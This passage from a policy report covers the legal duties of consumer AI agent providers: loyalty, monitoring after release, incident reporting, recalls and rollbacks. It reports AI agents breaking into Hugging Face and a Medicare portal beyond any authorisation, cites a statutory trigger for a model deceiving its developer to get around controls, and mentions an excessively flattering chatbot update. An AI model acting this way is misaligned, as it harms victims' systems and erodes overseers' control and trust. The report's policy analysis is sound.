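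For consumer agents, the strength of Khan and Pozen's objection depends on how the provider makes money. The objection is serious if the provider depends on advertising, since real loyalty might destroy its business, but much weaker if it charges subscriptions and would lose only some additional commissions. The AI AGENT Act also does some of what Khan and Pozen wanted, because it combines the duty of loyalty with rules that open large platforms to competitors.

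Businesses usually object that such duties are vague and expensive. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to strain companies that depend on behavioural advertising and to push agent providers towards subscriptions and flat fees. In 2016, the US Department of Labor required more retirement advisers to act in their clients' best interest. Financial firms raised similar objections, arguing that the standard would invite lawsuits and make small accounts unprofitable. The department estimated that compliance would cost about $16 billion over ten years but that savers would gain more. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018 because the department had exceeded its authority, so nobody learned which side was right.

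The complaint about vagueness is fair when the options differ in several ways. If one hotel costs $190 and another costs $205 but is next to the guest's meeting, reasonable people will disagree about which is the loyal choice, and the provider should not face a penalty for either. In Case C, however, the rooms are equal and the payment is secret, so the problem is clear without a theory of the guest's best interest. A narrower duty could forbid providers from letting payments change which offer the agent chooses. The provider could still decide how to weigh price against location, as long as it applied the same weights to hotels that pay and hotels that don't.

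## Duties after release: monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal

An agent that treats paying and non-paying hotels alike at launch may stop doing so after the next update. A toaster does not change in this way, and its maker has little influence over it after it is sold. The provider of a hosted agent can still alter or stop it at any time.

A bad software update can also reach every user within the hour, whereas a bad batch of toasters fails over months and only in some kitchens. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. In case D the fault would be harder to notice, because the agent keeps booking rooms and only the cancellation terms are wrong.

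CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages. If the agent provider in case D had first given the new model to 1% of its users, about 400 people would have lost a total of $36,000 before anyone else was at risk. A staged release helps only if someone checks the results of each stage before starting the next. If the update made the agent ignore "refundable" in one booking in 20, 59 trial bookings would give a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A provider could run that many in a simulated shop every day.

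The AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after release only if the systems are high-risk. For those systems, Nannini and colleagues find it difficult to distinguish adaptive behaviour that the provider anticipated from a "substantial modification", which can require a new conformity assessment. This difficulty doesn't arise in Case D because the model provider knows when it changed the model.

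### Incidents, near misses, corrections and withdrawals

An *incident* is an event in which an agent harms its user or someone else, or does something nobody authorised. A *near miss* is an event in which the same kind of fault occurs but causes no harm, for example when a guest spots "non-refundable" on the approval screen and cancels the booking. A *correction* removes the fault while the service stays available. A *withdrawal* stops the service, or the faulty part of it, for some or all users.

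EU product-safety law defines "withdrawal" more narrowly, as keeping a product in the supply chain from reaching consumers, and reserves "recall" for products that consumers already have. A hosted agent has no stock in warehouses and nothing for the user to send back, so the provider can do both by turning the agent off on its server.

Standards should define near misses separately from incidents that cause harm, because near misses usually come first. If guests normally cancel 2% of an agent's bookings at the approval screen and the rate rises to 10% overnight, the provider has a warning before most of the losses occur.

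### Who must report, and how fast

Seven sets of rules might require a report about a consumer agent or its model. Product-safety law takes the oldest approach, requiring makers to report dangers as well as accidents. In an example from the European Commission, a manufacturer that discovers its folding chair can collapse must correct the fault, inform consumers and notify the authorities through an online gateway. It must also report any accident the chair has already caused.

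California and New York require reports of "critical safety incidents", which SB 53 defines as any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

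The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) contrasts California's 15-day reporting window with New York's 72-hour one. New York also has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster adds that members of the public will also be able to report incidents, and that a report must state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

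| Rules | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Manufacturer to national authorities | Dangerous product, or an accident causing death or serious harm to health or safety | Immediately for a dangerous product; without undue delay for an accident | No |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer to the CPSC | Breach of a safety rule, a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days to investigate | No |
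| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Weakness that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details; final report 14 days after a fix exists, or for an incident one month after the details | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to national authority | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No |
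| AI Act and Code of Practice, systemic-risk models | Model provider to AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
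| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |

The $3.6 million loss does not meet these tests. Nobody is hurt, which rules out both product-safety laws even if the agent counts as a product. No attacker is involved and the agent's security is intact, so the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply. A hotel agent is not normally a high-risk system. The best argument for a duty to report is that 40,000 lost refunds amount to "serious harm to property" caused by a systemic-risk model, but "property" here more naturally means things that can be damaged or destroyed, and each guest has lost only $90.

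The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, ahead of most of the Act. If the agent in case B is an installed app, its provider could have to warn the authorities within 24 hours after a single fraudster exploits a weakness in it to take $480. The provider in case D could lose its users $3.6 million without having to tell anyone.

### A threshold based on total consumer loss

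Legislators could close this gap by requiring a report once the losses from a single cause pass a fixed total. Suppose the bookings in case D occur evenly over 20 days and cost users $180,000 a day. Losses would pass a $100,000 threshold after about 13 hours. If the provider notices this at once and stops the fault when its report is due, total losses would be about $640,000 under a 72-hour deadline and $2.8 million under a 15-day deadline.

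The assumption that the provider notices the fault at once is weak. By the time losses reach $100,000, the fault has affected 1,112 guests. If one in 50 complains, the provider has 22 complaints, which could easily get lost among complaints about other problems. If the rule counted only losses that users report, a provider could postpone its duty by not looking for others. The rule would therefore also have to count losses that the provider could find by comparing its own records of requests and bookings.

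The words "from a single cause" keep routine errors from triggering incident reports. An agent that makes 10 million bookings a month and gets one in 1,000 wrong, at $90 each, costs its users $900,000 a month without any new fault. Its provider should disclose that error rate, but the authority would learn nothing from a new incident report every few days. A fixed total can also miss incidents at small companies. If a start-up has 800 users and its agent costs each of them $90, the loss is $72,000 and no report is due. A second trigger, such as harm to 10% of users, would cover this case.

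Financial regulation offers precedents for deciding which incidents companies must report. EU rules on the digital resilience of financial firms use several criteria to decide whether an incident is major, including costs and losses above €100,000 and effects on more than 10% of the clients using a service. The €100,000 criterion counts the firm's own costs, including any compensation it pays, so a firm that compensates nobody may stay below it. A threshold for AI agents should count users' losses. Australia comes closer by requiring licensed financial firms to report a breach within 30 days if it is likely to cause clients material loss.

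Someone also has to tell the other companies in the chain about the fault. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a weakness in a component must report it to the component's maker. Under a similar duty in case D, the first agent provider to discover the fault would have to tell the model provider, which should then warn everyone else who builds on the model.

### What two incidents in 2026 show about notice

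Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents provide some evidence of how these duties might work in practice, though neither is known to have involved a consumer agent. In July, agents running models still under development broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The agent that broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

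| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | July | 19 June |
| Victim becomes aware | In the days before 16 July, through its own monitoring | 11 September, on reading OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI knows of its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns of the break-in | 16 July | By 24 September |

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) while it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customers' data and did not know which AI model was responsible. Even so, it told users to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned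 that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

The Medicare case went more slowly. OpenAI's security team recorded the breach within 54 days, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at least 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said in its email that it had found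 no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

A 15-day deadline running from 12 August would have required a notice by 27 August, two weeks before the actual one, and a 72-hour deadline would have required it by 15 August. Neither would have shortened the weeks before OpenAI looked. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the breach fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. Australian privacy law generally gives organisations 30 days to assess whether a data breach is likely to cause serious harm, according to The Medical Republic's *Delay in cyber attack notification ‘not acceptable’, says expert*, but that scheme concerns personal information.

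In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and accepted that it should have responded better. Its reporting was slow, but even a prompt report about a consumer agent does little good if the authority checks its inbox only once a day. An authority therefore needs a staffed channel for reports.

### What recall could mean for software

The US car safety regulator already treats some software fixes as recalls. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it issued an over-the-air update as the remedy. Four months later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, partly because updated cars had crashed. A provider that reports a correction should therefore have to show that the correction removed the fault.

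The fastest correction is often a *rollback*, which restores the previous version. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed a ChatGPT update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. But a rollback also restores the previous version's weaknesses. Judging by Anthropic's browser tests without added safeguards, a provider that went back from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 to fix case D could make case B several times more likely. An agent provider that rents its model can roll back only if the supplier keeps the earlier version running. A minimum standard could require suppliers to do so for some months after each change.

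Disabling one function is often better than withdrawing the whole agent. In case D, the provider could leave the search working and have the user complete each payment, which would turn the agent from an operator back into an assistant. Guests would lose some convenience but keep the rest of the service.

Neither measure helps people who already hold a non-refundable room. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a company that recalls a product must directly notify the affected consumers it can identify, and may not play down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". It must generally offer them a choice of at least two remedies from among repair, replacement and a refund of at least the purchase price. An agent's provider could easily send such a notice because it knows every affected booking, and the notice would be far more useful than a release note about "bug fixes".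 But a refund of the $20 subscription would cover less than a quarter of the $90 loss. A recall duty for agents should cover the loss itself. The provider could then use its own records to pay all 40,000 guests, without waiting for claims that most would never make.

Withdrawing an agent completely can do more damage than the fault. In an invented example, an agent pays household bills, 30,000 of which fall due each day, each with a late fee of $30. Shutting it down without warning could cost users $900,000 a day, five times the daily loss in case D. People who rely on the agent because a disability makes websites hard to use would also lose that help. In December 2016, Samsung decided to release an update disabling the remaining Galaxy Note 7 phones, whose batteries could catch fire. The American carrier Verizon at first refused to distribute it because some customers had no other phone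 for emergencies over the holidays.

A provider should immediately withdraw an agent that is sending money to fraudsters. In other cases, the provider should first finish or safely cancel tasks in progress, give users a list of payments due and let them export their settings.

### The Secure AI Development Act

The US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would create a voluntary alternative to these reporting duties. Senator Mark Warner introduced it in July alongside the AI AGENT Act. The bill would give NIST a year to set up a channel for companies, public bodies, campaign groups and researchers to report confirmed or suspected incidents, and a public database of the incidents NIST considers suitable.

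The bill defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases" the risk that an AI system will endanger life, health, property or the environment. This covers near misses, because an event can qualify without causing harm. The definition may also fit case D better than any other here, because it mentions property without requiring the harm to be serious, and because the database would prioritize widely used commercial systems, among others. NIST would have to publish examples of a material increase within 180 days.

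Reports would be exempt from public-records laws, and NIST would have to anonymise the people and organisations affected unless they agreed to be named. NIST would also have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident. The text does not specify whether "those affected" includes the agent provider. If it does, a guest could read in the database that an agent ignores cancellation terms without learning which one.

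King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that the same bill would require providers of frontier models to give the National Security Agency access for testing at least 21 days before release. A provider that missed this deadline could avoid enforcement by withdrawing the model and granting access within seven days of a warning. The bill has no equivalent provision for withdrawing a model that is costing consumers money.

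A House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would instead require certain model developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. Both bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

### Whether reporting does more harm than good

Regulators can receive more reports than they can use. The US Food and Drug Administration gets over two million reports a year about medical devices, many of them incomplete. It once let some manufacturers summarise well-known problems in periodic reports, which is a sensible way to reduce the volume, but it kept the summaries out of its public database. In 2019 journalists revealed that these summaries covered more than a million incidents, and the agency ended the programme. Summaries would also suit the ordinary errors of shopping agents, as long as the summaries are public. Companies could then file individual reports only for losses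 above the threshold.

The worry that reports expose weaknesses is reasonable in case B, but it justifies only keeping them confidential until a fix exists, which existing rules largely provide for. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and the Cyber Resilience Act allows authorities to delay passing on sensitive details. Confidentiality is much less justified in case D, because a fraudster gains nothing from learning that an agent overlooks the word "refundable".

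Aviation provides the best evidence on how to get people to report mistakes candidly. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain about six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The scheme now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

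This strongly supports protecting people who report near misses, but gives little support for making all reporting voluntary. The protection excludes accidents, which airlines must report under separate rules. Pilots also have a reason to report because they share the danger with their passengers, whereas a company that reports a fault may lose sales and be sued. Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, began receiving reports in 2018 of people and objects being pulled under one of its treadmills. Although the law set a 24-hour deadline for telling the CPSC, Peloton had more than 150 reports, including one of a child's death, by the time it did so in 2021. It later agreed to pay $19 million, mostly for the delay.

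Employees may speak up when their company does not, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 53 protects whistleblowers while RAISE has no such provision. A company that promptly reports actual losses might reasonably receive a lower fine. But reporting should not reduce what the company owes its users, or the 40,000 guests in case D would receive less money because the company reported promptly.
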